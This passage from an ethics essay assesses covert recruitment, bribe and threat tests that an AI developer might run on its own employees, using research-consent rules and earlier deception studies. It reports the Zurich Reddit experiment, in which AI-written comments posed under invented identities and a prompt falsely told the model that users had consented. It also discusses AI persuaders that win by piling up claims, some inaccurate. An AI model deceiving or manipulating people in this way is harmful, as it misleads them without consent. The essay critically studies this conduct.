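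Whether employees would object is harder to establish. In its rulemaking, the FDA considered a research paper's argument that many potential subjects would rather not be in a study that waived their consent, and that waivers should therefore be rare. The agency agreed that a study's acceptability to its subjects matters. But it declined to make researchers prove that most subjects would agree, because people decide for many different reasons and the proof would be a heavy burden for low-risk studies. An employer still should not assume agreement. It can ask, for example by describing a hypothetical test to former staff or to people in similar jobs elsewhere.

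Another commenter proposed that researchers who receive a waiver should still write the consent form they would have used, from the subject's point of view. The FDA rejected this "as if" form as a burden with no clear benefit. For an employer, though, writing one seems easy and useful. The form for the contact test would be dull, telling employees that they may get one message from an invented firm and that the company will count the reports. The form for the bribe test would have to explain that the company will offer employees a fortune to commit a crime and will record their answer. It would also have to say whether they could lose their job for accepting. If a manager would be embarrassed to show that form to the staff, that is good evidence that the staff would object.

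The last of the five findings concerns giving people information afterwards, which mostly means debriefing. The advisory committee thought it especially relevant to deception research, though the phrase "whenever appropriate" gives the board some discretion. A developer that planned never to tell its staff about a recruitment test would need an unusually good reason.

### Why the exemption for mild interventions does not help

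Some low-risk research is exempt from most of the Common Rule. For a developer hoping to exempt the contact test, the most promising category is "benign behavioral interventions" (46.104(d)(3)). The current text, eCFR's *Protection of Human Subjects*, requires such an intervention to be brief, harmless and painless, with no significant lasting effect, and the researcher must have no reason to think that people will find it offensive or embarrassing. A polite message from a recruiter looks about as mild as one of the permitted examples, in which people decide how to divide a small sum of money between themselves and someone else.

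The difficulty is that subjects must agree beforehand. If the study will deceive them about its nature or purpose, they must also be told in advance that they will be unaware of it or misled about it, and agree to take part on those terms. Guidance from the same advisory committee, published by HHS (2017), limits the exemption to people who know they are in a study. A study that changed the timing of a pedestrian crossing and filmed people's reactions would not qualify unless the pedestrians had agreed to take part. A study of restaurant tipping could qualify because the diners agreed to take part, knowing that the researchers would reveal some aspects of it only at the end.

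Advance agreement might bring the contact test within the exemption if the developer also protected people's identities or had a board check its privacy safeguards. It would not exempt the information test, because the committee takes "brief" to mean a few minutes to a few hours on a single day, and the fake consultancy courts its target for weeks.

The bribe test has a different problem, which is that it could humiliate the employee. In another of the committee's examples, college students use a simulated dating app, and a member of the research team, posing as a prospective date, rejects each of them. The students have agreed to the study and know that the researchers are withholding some of its aims and methods. The committee still refused the exemption, because the rejection and the explanation afterwards would make many students feel ashamed and humiliated. An employee who agrees to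 sell the company's model weights, then learns that the buyer was its own security team, has far more to be ashamed of than a rejected student.

### The precedent of phishing experiments

With no exemption available, a covert test would have to satisfy all five findings. Phishing experiments offer the best precedent. In *Ethics and Phishing Experiments* (2018), Resnik and Finn defend running them without consent on the grounds that phishing does great damage and realistic experiments help develop defences against it.

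The case for studying phishing without full consent fits the findings required for a waiver fairly closely. Phishing emails are part of ordinary life online, so one more that does no damage adds little risk if the researchers handle any data carefully. People who expect such an email become more suspicious, so full consent would distort the result. The researchers can protect people's rights and welfare by keeping the results confidential and letting people opt out before the research begins. Afterwards, they can explain what they did.

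This argument applies well to the contact test. AI researchers hear from recruiters regularly, and a recruiter's message is usually less alarming than an email claiming that someone has broken into their bank account. If anything, the test is milder, since it involves no request for a password or other confidential information.

Resnik and Finn note, however, that the experiments they defend stop short of asking recipients to break the law or disclose other people's confidential information. The information test exceeds that limit when the fake consultancy asks for non-public details of the employee's work. Those details belong to the company, the employee has almost certainly promised to protect them, and knowingly selling trade secrets can be a federal crime. The earlier interview and harmless trial report stay within the limit, but by that stage the tester has already spent some weeks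 building a false relationship.

The tester asked the employee to leak information, and the employee believed he was doing so when he agreed. This is true even if the information goes only to the employer's own security team, which the employer could reasonably cite to answer a worry about security.

The line is less sharp than it looks, because many phishing tests ask for a company password, which protects other people's data. The better distinction is probably whether the person realizes they may be doing something wrong. Someone who types a password into a fake login page thinks this is routine, while someone who sells information about the next model's size to a consultancy knows, or at least suspects, that it is wrong. A phishing experiment therefore mostly shows who overlooked a warning sign, whereas the information test can show who was willing to break a promise.

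The bribe test crosses the line with its first message, which openly asks for theft or for help with an illegal intrusion. The threat test also crosses it if the adversary demands secrets. Even if the adversary demands something lawful, the tester is trying to use fear to coerce a person, which the argument for phishing experiments does not cover.

### Stricter policies and other codes

Some universities have turned similar limits into policy. Northwestern University's *Guidance for Research Involving Deception or Incomplete Disclosure* (2023) forbids researchers to use deception that puts participants in a position to engage in illegal or stigmatizing behaviour. This plainly rules out the bribe test. It probably rules out the information test too, because even if handing secrets to one's own employer is not a crime, colleagues would think badly of anyone who had tried to sell them. The policy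 applies whether or not the participant misbehaves, so a developer could not defend the bribe test by pointing out that every employee refused.

Northwestern also bars deception about significant aspects of a study that would affect people's willingness to take part. Oregon State University's *Research Involving Deception* has a similar ban, and adds that deception is generally unacceptable if, in the board's judgment, the participant "may have declined" after hearing the study's true purpose. Read literally, this would forbid even the contact test, because somebody in a company of several hundred people would surely decline. Such policies were written mainly for volunteers, who sign a form and should not discover later that they signed up for something else. It is unclear how a board would apply the wording to people who never signed anything. It could ask whether employees in general would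 refuse, which is close to the advisory committee's question about rights and welfare, and on that reading a mild contact test could be allowed.

Oregon State's guidance also requires researchers to describe the alternatives to deception they considered, explain why they rejected them, and report how people reacted to similar deceptions in earlier studies. A developer would struggle with the last requirement, because hardly any recruitment tests of ordinary employees have been published.

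Standard 8.07 of the psychologists' code, parts of which Oregon State University reproduces, permits deception if the study's significant scientific, educational or applied value justifies it and no effective non-deceptive alternative is feasible. It forbids deceiving people about research that is reasonably expected to cause physical pain or severe emotional distress. This is looser on risk than the Common Rule's waiver, since a study can be well above minimal risk without causing severe distress. The threat test still fails. The bribe test might narrowly meet the distress limit, and would then depend on whether the developer could show that the test's value justified the deception.

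The code has a separate standard, 8.05, for research without consent. It lets psychologists dispense with consent when they study job or organizational effectiveness at a workplace, provided that the study would not reasonably be expected to cause distress or harm, poses no risk to participants' employability, and protects their confidentiality. A contact test that reports only totals could meet those conditions, but one that gives managers named results could not, because an employee who failed might lose a promotion or a job. The standard also lets psychologists dispense with consent where law or institutional regulations permit it, so a research board's waiver would be another way to run a test without consent.

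Canada's TCPS 2 is closer to the Common Rule. A Canadian board can approve a departure from ordinary consent only if the research poses minimal risk, the departure is unlikely to harm participants' welfare, and the researchers could not properly answer their question if they had to obtain prior consent. The policy's glossary defines "impracticable" as hardship severe enough to jeopardize the research, not mere inconvenience. The largest difference is that researchers must, where possible and appropriate, debrief participants afterwards and let them refuse consent retrospectively and withdraw their data. Under that standard, an employee who had accepted a bribe from a fake buyer could ask the company to delete the result. Few security teams would agree to run the test on those terms, which suggests that their interest in it is not mainly scientific.

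### The Zurich experiment on Reddit

A recent study had a plausible argument for secrecy but seriously mishandled consent. Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich secretly posted AI-written comments on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum with nearly four million users. People there post an opinion, invite others to argue against it, and award a "delta" to a reply that changes their mind.

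*Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), the researchers' own summary, describes comments on 1,061 posts. The researchers excluded deleted posts, which left 478 for analysis. For some posts, a second AI model read the author's last 100 posts and comments and guessed the person's gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics so that the reply could use them. These personalized comments earned a delta 18% of the time, compared with 17% for comments written without personal details and 9% for comments from a model trained to imitate the forum's successful comments. Comments by human users earned one about 3% of the time.

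Some of the accounts used invented identities. Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) describes a complaint from the forum's moderators, who said these identities included a rape victim, a trauma counsellor specializing in abuse, and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. The researchers admitted breaking the forum's rule against AI-written comments and apologized. But they said that disclosing the AI would have made the study unfeasible, that the subject was too important to leave unstudied, and that they had checked every comment for harmful content.

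The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash* quotes instructions that falsely told the AI model that the users had given informed consent and agreed to donate their data. The instructions also told the model not to worry about ethics or privacy.

The university confirmed that the ethics committee of its arts and social sciences faculty had reviewed a wider project on using AI to reduce political polarization, and that the work on online forums was one of the project's four studies (Ho, 2025). The researchers wrote in their summary that the committee approved the study. The university gave a more qualified account in 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing Formal Legal Demands Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*. It said the committee had warned that the experiment would be "exceptionally challenging" and had advised the researchers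 to justify their approach better, inform participants as much as possible and comply fully with the platform's rules. The university also said that the committee's decisions were not legally binding.

The researchers told the moderators about the experiment after it ended, and the moderators told the forum in April 2025. The moderators also complained to the university and asked it to block publication. The university formally warned the lead researcher but at first defended the work, arguing that the risks were minimal and that suppressing the findings would be out of proportion to their importance. Casey Fiesler, an information scientist at the University of Colorado, called the experiment one of the worst violations of research ethics she had ever seen. Reddit banned the accounts and prepared formal legal demands, and the researchers decided not to publish.

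The Common Rule did not govern this Swiss study, but the five findings it requires for a waiver of consent help show where the study failed. The researchers had a fair case that asking for consent first was impracticable. Earlier experiments had mostly used paid participants who knew they were being observed, and forum users would have read the comments differently if they had known which ones came from a machine. The moderators pointed out that OpenAI had tested its models' persuasiveness on a downloaded copy of the forum's discussions, without experimenting on anyone who had not consented. That method is a real alternative for some purposes, but it cannot show whether a live reply changes its reader's mind. The university and its critics disagreed about whether the risk was minimal. The researchers did tell people about the experiment afterwards.

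The case for omitting consent was weakest on rights and welfare. A board could have seen from the community's own rules that users would object. The moderators also said they gladly help researchers who approach them first. The researchers reported that no user raised concerns during the study that AI had written the comments, but this is not evidence that users would have accepted the deception, because people cannot object to a deception they have not noticed.

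A developer planning a recruitment test could make the same mistake. After months of fake approaches without a complaint, the security team might infer that the staff do not mind. If the company has told employees that it will not contact them under false identities, or if their representatives have already objected to such tests, a reviewer should treat that as strong evidence against a waiver, however good the scientific case for surprise is.

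## Tricking people and tempting them into wrongdoing

A deceptive test can lead an employee to make a mistake, such as typing a password into a fake login page during a phishing test. It can also lead an employee to do something they know is wrong, as the bribe test can. The employee doesn't know that the buyer is fictitious, but does understand what the buyer is asking for.

We can tell tricking from tempting by asking whether the employee would have acted badly if everything they believed had been true. Typing a password into a genuine login page would have been fine, but agreeing to a genuine buyer's offer would have meant agreeing to help steal the company's most valuable property. The contact test does not tempt anyone on this measure, because there is nothing wrong with answering a real advisory firm. In the threat test, an employee who gives in does betray the company, but out of a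 fear that most people would accept as at least a partial excuse.

The information test may trick people or tempt them into wrongdoing. An engineer may tell the fake consultancy that her team has dropped a certain training method, thinking everyone in the field already knows. A colleague may give the same answer for the same fee after asking not to be named in the report. The employer would get the same answer from both, and both would count equally as "failures". The tester could remove doubt about what people knew by having the consultancy say outright that its client wants material the company would not release. Anyone who answered after that would know they were giving away such material, but the test would then be tempting people into wrongdoing instead of checking for carelessness.

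The difference affects how an employer can use a result. The engineer needs a clearer explanation of what counts as confidential, which training can provide. Her colleague already knew the rule, so teaching it to him again is unlikely to help. The harm also differs, because people who fall for a trick feel foolish, while people who accept a bribe may experience what research ethicists call inflicted insight, learning something about themselves that they never asked to know.

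### Nurses and an order by telephone

Some deceptions fall between tricking people and tempting them into wrongdoing. In 1966 the psychiatrist Charles Hofling and his colleagues published an experiment on nurses at work in an American hospital. A man the nurse had never met phoned her, gave his name as Dr Smith, and told her to give a patient 20 mg of a drug called Astroten. He said he would sign the paperwork when he arrived. The researchers had invented the drug and put a bottle of harmless pills in the ward's cabinet, labelled with a maximum daily dose of 10 mg. The drug was not on the approved list, and hospital rules barred nurses from taking telephone orders from doctors they did not know.

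Twenty-one of the 22 nurses set out to give the overdose. A hidden observer stopped them before they reached the patient. The researchers had described the situation to 12 other nurses and 21 nursing students, and 31 of those 33 had said they would refuse.

The nurses had nothing to gain, so they were not tempted. They were deceived about Dr Smith, but even if he had been real, they would still have broken the rules and given twice the maximum dose. They seem to have assumed that a doctor's order made this acceptable. A recruiter can also exploit deference to authority, for instance by posing as an agent of the employee's own government who needs a copy of the model for an investigation.

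A later study suggests that the result depended heavily on the set-up. In 1977 Rank and Jacobson telephoned 18 nurses with a similar order, but used the name of a real doctor and a drug the nurses knew, and left them free to talk to colleagues. Only two were prepared to give the overdose. Several things changed at once, so it is hard to say which mattered most. Still, 95% and 11% are so far apart that neither figure can describe nurses in general or be much of a guide to any particular nurse.

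Hofling's nurses had not consented, and the experiment distressed some of them. In its defence, it exposed a weakness that hospitals could fix, for example by having a second person check unusual orders, and the researchers did not need to identify anyone to find it. An AI developer that telephoned its staff while posing as a government agent could make the same defence if it wanted to improve its procedure for such calls and kept no names, but not if it used the calls to decide whom to trust.

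### An invitation to a burglary

The closest research precedent for the bribe test is *Ubiquitous Watergate*, an experiment that the psychologists West, Gunn and Chernicky published in 1975. Three years earlier, burglars connected to President Nixon's re-election campaign had broken into the Democratic Party's offices in the Watergate building. The psychologists wanted to know whether fairly ordinary people would agree to a similar crime in the right circumstances.

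Schlenker and Forsyth (1977), in *On the Ethics of Psychological Research*, describe one version of the procedure. A man acting as a private detective approached criminology students and arranged a meeting with each, where he presented a plan to burgle a local advertising firm for evidence of tax evasion that the Internal Revenue Service needed. He went through the details of the crime, exchanged questions with the student and asked them to attend a final planning meeting. If the student balked, he tried to persuade them. At the end he explained the real reason for the meeting, and no burglary took place.

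West and colleagues divided 80 students among four versions of the offer:

| What the detective told the student | Share who agreed |
|---|---|
| A government agency wants the burglary, and you will have immunity if caught | 45% |
| A government agency wants the burglary, but you will have no immunity | 5% |
| A rival advertising firm wants the burglary, and will pay you $2,000 | 20% |
| The team only wants to see whether the plan works, and will steal nothing | 10% |

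With 20 students in each group, the gap between 45% and 5% is unlikely to be due to chance, but the gaps among the other three groups could easily be. The study therefore does not show that $2,000 (roughly $12,000 today) made any difference.

These figures give the share of students who agreed to a burglary plan after a persuasive man had pressed them, not the share who were willing to commit a crime unprompted or would have carried out the plan. The most successful offer was also partly deceptive. A student who was told that the tax authority needed the documents and had promised immunity might well have concluded that the burglary was more or less official. On that reading, some of the 45% resemble Hofling's nurses more than they resemble an employee who takes $500,000 from a stranger.

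Immediately after the study, the journal printed a comment on its ethics by the psychologist Stuart Cook, who had chaired the committee that wrote the American Psychological Association's 1973 principles for research on people. Cook objected that students who had agreed to a burglary could be left with guilt and a loss of self-esteem. West and colleagues did not report that anyone was upset, but this is weak reassurance, because people who have just embarrassed themselves have a motive to play down their distress in front of the person who caught them.

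An employer would be in a worse position than West and colleagues, whose students never had to deal with the detective again. An employee who accepts a fake bribe and isn't fired has to keep working for the people who arranged it.

### Judging a test by how many people fail it

The burglary study might have been harmful even if every student had refused. The psychologist Stanley Milgram suspected that critics judged his own experiments by how the volunteers behaved. He had volunteers told to give another person what they believed were severe electric shocks, and in the early studies about 65% continued to the highest setting. Milgram asked whether anyone would have protested if every volunteer had stopped at the first sign of the other person's discomfort.

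Schlenker and Forsyth tested this. They gave 132 high-school students an accurate description of Milgram's method with made-up results, and had 180 college students read about either Milgram's study or the immunity version of the burglary study. Some booklets said 10% of participants had fully complied, and others said 85%. Separately, the booklets varied the share of participants who had come close to nervous collapse, giving either a low figure (5% or 10%) or a high one (40%).

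Readers who learned that compliance was high thought the experiment posed a greater threat to the participants' dignity and welfare than readers who learned it was low. Among the college students, the average rating on a 15-point scale was 9.4 with high compliance and 7.9 with low. Their average ratings of how ethical and moral the study was also differed in the expected direction, but not by a statistically reliable amount. The share of participants on the verge of collapse had no effect on either rating.

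A developer should expect the same from outsiders. If it ran the bribe test and every employee refused, the story would probably be about a loyal workforce, but if a third accepted, it would be a scandal, even though the company had done the same thing to each person. A reviewer has to decide before the results are in, so the decision has to rest on what people are asked to do in the test, as it does under Northwestern's policy.

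More worryingly, readers' moral verdicts did not change when more participants were upset, even though readers gave higher estimates of psychological harm. A lack of public outrage would therefore be poor evidence that a recruitment test had done no damage.

People's moral outlook also affects what they count as relevant. Schlenker and Forsyth used a questionnaire to group college students by their views on moral rules and on harm. The 27 students in one group accepted general moral rules but also accepted some harm for the sake of benefits. Their verdicts tended to follow how much they thought the study had taught, and were not reliably related to how much harm they thought it had done. A group of 55 stricter students showed nearly the reverse. The group of 27 is too small to support firm conclusions, but a security team that reviews its own test may well consist mostly of people like them.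 That is a reason to have an outsider review the plan, preferably one who dislikes the idea.

In the same study, readers who had seen the invented results said they would have predicted something close to them. Managers who receive the results of a recruitment test will probably also feel that they expected the outcome, whatever it was. If they wrote down their predictions beforehand, they could check whether the test taught them anything.

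### When an employer entraps its staff

In *Entrapment behind the firewall*, Luck (2019) discusses what he calls internal cyber-stings, in which an organisation entices its own members into a controlled attack to catch them. In his main example, a bank hires a hacker to look for weaknesses in its systems. The security manager worries that the hacker will use her access to steal, and leaves a vulnerable account where she is sure to notice it. The hacker transfers the money out, which alerts security.

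Luck borrows his definition of entrapment from the philosophers Hill, McLeod and Tanyi. It has five conditions:

1. Someone, the agent, plans for a target to perform an act.
2. The act is of a kind that is criminal, immoral, embarrassing or socially frowned upon.
3. The agent brings it about by solicitation, persuasion or incitement.
4. The agent intends there to be evidence that would link the act to the target.
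5. The agent intends that someone will be able to prosecute or expose the target for it.

The definition is morally neutral, so entrapment can be justified. It also covers private employers, whereas the criminal defence of entrapment generally concerns inducement by law enforcement officers.

The contact test is not entrapment under this definition, because the employer does not plan for anyone to do wrong. The bribe test meets all five conditions if the employer wants to know who accepts. The information test probably does too, once the consultancy asks for something the employee clearly should not sell. The threat test fits the definition less well, because the third condition is about persuading people and a blackmailer coerces them, but this difference hardly makes the test more acceptable.

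But if an outside firm ran the bribe test and gave the employer only totals that couldn't be traced to individuals, the fourth and fifth conditions would not be met, and the test would no longer be entrapment in this sense. Anonymity would give employees important protection from punishment and exposure. An employee who said yes would still have been tempted into agreeing to a crime at the employer's invitation, and might still feel the guilt that worried Cook.

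Luck proposes four things that strengthen an organisation's moral reason for a sting, but adds that they may not be enough to justify it. Likewise, a surgeon who finds a tumour has a stronger reason to operate but still needs the patient's permission.

Luck first argues that an employer has more reason to run a sting if the target has consented to the possibility of one, perhaps as a standard condition of employment. He compares this to a doctor who tells a patient that one of several treatments will be a placebo, without saying which. He accepts that forewarned staff may be harder to catch, but points out that criminals know about undercover officers and are still fooled by them. None of the four example tests currently has this kind of consent.

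High stakes also help justify a sting. In Luck's comparison, a company that wants to catch people who use too much toilet paper has almost no moral reason for a sting, while an intelligence agency guarding secrets from hostile groups has a much stronger one. An AI developer whose models could do serious damage in the wrong hands is closer to the agency. But Luck's argument assumes that the sting lowers the risk. If the developer could not explain how a bribe test would make theft of the model weights less likely, even very valuable weights would not justify the test.

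Evidence of predisposition is the consideration that counts most against the example tests. Luck asks the reader to imagine someone who has no reason to distrust their partner but builds an online profile of the partner's perfect match to see whether the partner will respond. Nearly everyone has some small disposition to do wrong, and enough encouragement will bring it out, so the person who builds the trap may cause a betrayal that would not otherwise have happened. If there were already signs of cheating, the trap would be more likely to reveal cheating that was happening anyway.

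In all four tests the employer has no reason to suspect the people it approaches, so it cannot use suspicion to justify approaching them. An employer could wait until it had evidence, such as a record of someone copying files against the rules, but it would then be investigating a suspect, and a survey of the whole staff would no longer be the right comparison. A foreign passport or a parent abroad does not show that someone is disposed to betray anyone, though it may show that an adversary has a way to put pressure on them.

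Luck's last consideration is that the inducement should be low. He imagines Thomas Anderson, an unemployed programmer waiting for a job interview, who sits down at a computer where someone has left an email account open. The newest message has the subject line "Questions to ask Thomas Anderson during the interview today", and Anderson reads it. The company planted the message to find out whether candidates respect other people's privacy, but it learned very little because the bait was so tempting. It would have learned more from a duller subject line about getting into the executive bathroom.

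### Why a large offer reveals little about a person

Luck states that the more it takes to get someone to do wrong, the weaker the predisposition that the act reveals.

Suppose a developer has 1,000 employees, and 10 of them are seriously inclined to sell secrets. A small offer attracts 6 of those 10 and 10 of the other 990. Of the 16 who accept, about 38% were already inclined to sell secrets. A huge offer attracts 9 of the 10, but also 297 of the others. Of the 306 who accept, only about 3% were already inclined to. A randomly chosen employee has a 1% chance of being one of the 10, so accepting the huge offer barely changes the estimate. These numbers are invented, but accepting any offer that many honest people would accept is similarly weak evidence that someone was already inclined to sell secrets.

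Refusing the huge offer, by contrast, is fairly good evidence of reliability, because only one of the 694 people who refuse it belongs to the inclined group. The evidence is weaker in practice, because some people refuse only when they suspect a test.

The security team could reasonably reply that it is not concerned with character. A hostile state would offer $500,000, so the company needs to know what its staff would do for that amount, and an offer of $500 would not show this. The company can use a large offer to measure how exposed it is as a whole. But if it finds that 306 people in 1,000 would accept, that is a reason to tighten access to the weights, not a good reason to dismiss those 306 people, nearly all of whom would have worked honestly for years if left alone. The company does not need to know who they are to tighten access.

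Managers probably would not keep the two purposes apart. Gilbert and Malone (1995), in *The Correspondence Bias*, review a long line of research on how people infer someone's lasting character from behaviour that the situation fully explains. For example, in a second study for the burglary experiment, West and colleagues had other students read about the plan and explain why a person had agreed or refused. These readers tended to point to the person's character, while the students who had received the offer pointed more to the circumstances. A manager who reads that an engineer accepted a bribe is in the same position as those readers, and is likely to give a name on a list more weight than it should have.

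The people who design a test may also misjudge how strong its inducement is. In *Underestimating our unethical influence*, Bohns and Xu report experiments in which university students predicted how easily they could get other students to tell a white lie or commit a small act of vandalism, then asked them to do it. The students who asked underestimated their own influence. Jarrett (2013), in *It's easier than you think to get people to commit bad deeds*, attributes this to the discomfort of refusing, which leads many people to do a small wrong rather than say no.

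Those requests were trivial, and a message is easier to ignore than a person standing in front of you. The bribe test, which arrives cold from a stranger, may put little social pressure on anyone. In the information test, however, by the time the consultancy asks for something confidential, the employee has had an interview, written a report, received money and perhaps come to like the contact. Each of those steps adds to the inducement, so a reviewer who looked only at the sum on offer would think the test far gentler than it is.

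*An Experimental Test of Criminal Behavior Among Juveniles and Young Adults* (2006) describes experiments in which high-school and college students could anonymously take real money from one another. Whether they stole, and how much, generally depended on the possible gain and the chance and severity of punishment. If theft varies with these incentives, a figure such as "8% of our staff failed" can't be interpreted unless the employer also reports the incentives used in the test.

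Repetition also adds to an inducement. An honest employee might have a 5% chance of giving in to any one approach, because it could come on a day when money is short or the boss has been unfair. Over twenty independent approaches, the chance of giving in at least once is about 64%. If an employer keeps trying until somebody fails, the result therefore mostly reflects how many times it tried.

### An AI system as the recruiter

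Persistent recruitment attempts used to take a lot of staff time, because a person had to play the recruiter. An AI system can now hold hundreds of these conversations at once, and it may be better at them than the people it replaces. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared AI systems with human persuaders in 18,978 conversations. The humans included the winners of a persuasion tournament, elite competitive debaters and professional fundraisers. All of them worked by text, and many could win bonuses of up to £1,000.

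In the experiments on political opinions, each participant rated a policy, discussed it with a person or an AI system, and rated it again. The AI systems shifted opinions by 4.6 percentage points more than the debaters did, although the debaters had helped choose the topics and had done about eight hours of paid research. The researchers also estimated a separate effect for each of the 275 debaters and laypeople, and none of these effects was larger than the AI average.

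The experiment on donations is closer to a recruitment test because it measured what people did. Participants talked to an AI system or to a fundraiser recruited through a British canvassing firm, and could then give some or all of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with people who had chatted about something unrelated, those who talked to a fundraiser gave about 7p more and those who talked to the AI system gave about 21p more.

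A security team could reasonably conclude that its fake recruiter should be an AI system. Real recruiters have begun to use AI-generated personas, as the FBI official quoted by Steptoe warned, and a test with a clumsy human recruiter might make the company overconfident. An AI recruiter is also more practical for research because the developer can have it approach everyone in roughly the same way and a reviewer can read what it wrote.

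An employee's failure against a highly persuasive recruiting system would be much harder to interpret. Such a system is a strong inducement, so the earlier arithmetic applies: the better it is at persuading ordinary people, the less the employer can learn about any one of them from its success. If it persuades people whom no human recruiter could, the employer will have learned something about the system.

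The effects in the experiments also faded. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months later, the AI systems' effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 among those who replied. They detected no remaining effect on donations after about four and a half months. If yielding to an AI recruiter is similar, a result from March may be a poor predictor of how the same person would behave in September. In that case, an employer that kept the result on file as a fact about the employee's loyalty would be recording a temporary effect of one conversation.

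It is uncertain how far these findings apply to bribery. The participants had agreed to take part in a study, though they did not know whether they were talking to a person or a machine. The largest sum at stake was £1, and it went to a good cause. Nobody tried to get them to do anything wrong. People who sense that a stranger wants them to break the law have additional reasons to resist, compared with people discussing public policy.

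The AI systems' advantage seems to come from making many factual claims. They made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers limited an AI system to messages of human length, sent at human speed, it made about 12 and did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching. Many factual claims can change someone's mind about a policy, but it is harder to see how they would make $500,000 more attractive. This is another reason an AI recruiter may have only a small advantage in the bribe test.

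AI persuasion may have a larger effect in the information test, where the employee has to decide whether a detail is really confidential and a recruiter can argue the point. An AI system could cite a dozen papers, interviews and job advertisements to show that the method is already public, and it might misdescribe some of them or cite some that don't exist. In the experiments, participants were largely unable to tell accurate claims from inaccurate ones, and the number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did. An employee persuaded this way would have misjudged what was secret rather than decided to sell a secret, but the employer would see only that the employee had sold information.

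A developer that still wanted to use an AI recruiter could limit it to human-length messages at human speed, forbid it to claim that confidential material is public, and fix the number of approaches in advance. The developer could also give a comparison group the same request in plain words, without persuasion. It could then measure how much the persuasion added by comparing only the groups' totals, and use the result to design training.

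## Minimal risk, and what a test can show in return

A review board could not waive consent for a test that posed more than minimal risk, whoever played the recruiter. Under the federal definition at 45 CFR 46.102(j), a study poses minimal risk if the anticipated harm or discomfort is no more likely and no worse than what people ordinarily meet in daily life, or in routine physical or psychological examinations. The University of Nevada, Reno's *351. Research Risks*, a guide for the university's researchers, gives the example of drawing a little blood from a healthy person, which is no riskier in a study than at a check-up. Besides physical harm, the University of Washington's *minimal risk* policy counts psychological, social, economic and legal harm, and a recruitment test could cause all four.

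The National Research Council's *Proposed Revisions to the Common Rule for the Protection of Human Subjects* (2014), an expert report on social and behavioural research, found that many boards concentrate on how bad an outcome would be and neglect how unlikely it is. Michelle Meyer has described this as treating every subject as an "eggshell" who might break at a touch. A board would make this mistake if it rejected the contact test because an employee might panic at a recruiter's message and resign. The threat test is different because it cannot work unless the employee is afraid.

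### Whose daily life?

The definition does not specify whose daily life sets the standard. The commission that wrote the Belmont Report wanted a uniform standard based on people in general. In 1981 the US health department, responding to public comments, wrote in its introduction to the regulations that it meant the research subjects' own lives. It put neither standard into the regulation. The National Research Council attributes years of inconsistent decisions to this omission, and its own panel on the subject could not agree on an answer in 2003.

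By 2014 the council saw a consensus that the risks faced by the general population should set the standard for minimal risk, mainly for reasons of justice. If each participant's own risks set the standard, researchers could expose people who are ill or live with violence to greater risks and still call those risks minimal. The council proposed adding the words "general population" to the definition and interpreting them as healthy people in safe surroundings. The current definition still doesn't include those words.

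The HHS advisory committee had reached a similar view in its 2008 letter. Under its approach, a board estimates the harm to the people who will be in the study, taking account of how vulnerable, resilient or experienced they are. It then compares that estimate with the familiar background risks of an average person's life, a threshold that stays the same whoever the subjects are.

One of the worked cases HHS published with the letter concerns discussion groups in South Asian villages devastated by a tsunami and civil unrest. Villagers who complained about the local authorities might be harmed if their complaints became known. That danger was no greater than the hunger, illness and violence they already lived with, but the committee still judged the study above minimal risk.

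The US Defense Department requires the fixed standard in its own research. According to the University of Washington's summary of the department's instruction, researchers may not count the on-duty dangers of service members, police officers and first responders as part of ordinary life. By contrast, Canada's national policy, quoted in Kwantlen Polytechnic University's guidance *Minimal Risk*, compares a study's risks with those that participants face in the parts of their everyday life "that relate to the research".

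### Staff who already hear from real recruiters

AI researchers often hear from headhunters, and some have probably heard from impostors. A security team could therefore argue that a fake approach adds no risk beyond what its staff ordinarily face.

Under the Canadian wording, this is a good argument for the contact test. It might even extend to the information test at a developer whose staff regularly get offers of paid work from sham consultancies. The developer would need evidence that such offers are regular. Little public evidence exists, but the developer could find some in its own log of reported approaches.

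The argument has a weakness even under that wording, because a real approach and an imitation carry different risks. An engineer meets plenty of recruiters in daily life, but they don't report to her boss. If she gives a real consultancy a careless half-answer, her employer will usually never hear of it. In the information test, the consultancy is really her employer, so the people who decide her pay are certain to receive the answer unless someone removes her name.

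The participants' own lives are also a poor standard for judging the risk of harsher tests. If the reported intimidation of Chinese AI researchers abroad counted as part of their ordinary lives, the threat test would be easiest to justify using on people who are already being threatened. An employer that sent fake recruiters every month would also raise the level of risk that counts as normal, because each test would make the next look more ordinary.

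Under the fixed standard, the security team must compare its test with an average person's life. Average people get unsolicited messages, job offers and a fair number of fraud attempts, so the contact test probably passes even if the team makes no claim about spies. They do not get offers of $500,000 to commit a serious crime, and they rarely spend weeks getting to know someone who is secretly assessing them.

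Staff's experience with recruiters still matters to the risk estimate if it reduces the harm. In another of the HHS cases, an interview about end-of-life decisions is too distressing for newly diagnosed cancer patients to count as minimal risk, but may be acceptable for members of a support group who have discussed the subject for months. For leukaemia patients, having had several bone marrow biopsies does not make another one minimal risk, because it hurts as much as the last and is just as likely to cause an infection. An engineer who deletes three recruiters' messages a week will hardly be upset by a fourth, but being used to recruiters does not make her less likely to lose her job over a bad answer.

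The two standards agree on the contact test, so the choice between them matters most for the information test. The fixed standard is fairer here, since an employee should not have less protection from her employer because foreign governments are also interested in her.

An employer would also have difficulty defending its test under the other half of the definition, as a routine psychological examination. Some employers give applicants integrity questionnaires, which ask, for instance, whether they have ever stolen from work. But those applicants know they are being tested, choose what to reveal, and do not agree to commit a crime during the test.

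### What each test could do to people

The contact test may embarrass people who replied warmly to a firm that does not exist. Another harm, peculiar to fake recruiters, is that a reply can reveal that someone is open to leaving. A manager who learns this may pass the employee over for a promotion, although the test was supposed to be about security.

In the information test, the employee may feel foolish or ashamed, and loses a contact they had come to like. If managers learn the result, the employee may lose access to sensitive projects or be dismissed. Staff with government security clearances usually have to report suspicious foreign contacts, so even those who merely let the conversation lapse might have to explain at their next review why they didn't report it. The employee may also have broken a contract. US law punishes attempts to sell trade secrets as well as completed sales, so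 an employee who tried to sell them to a fake buyer could still be prosecuted, and an employer's promise not to press charges does not bind a prosecutor.

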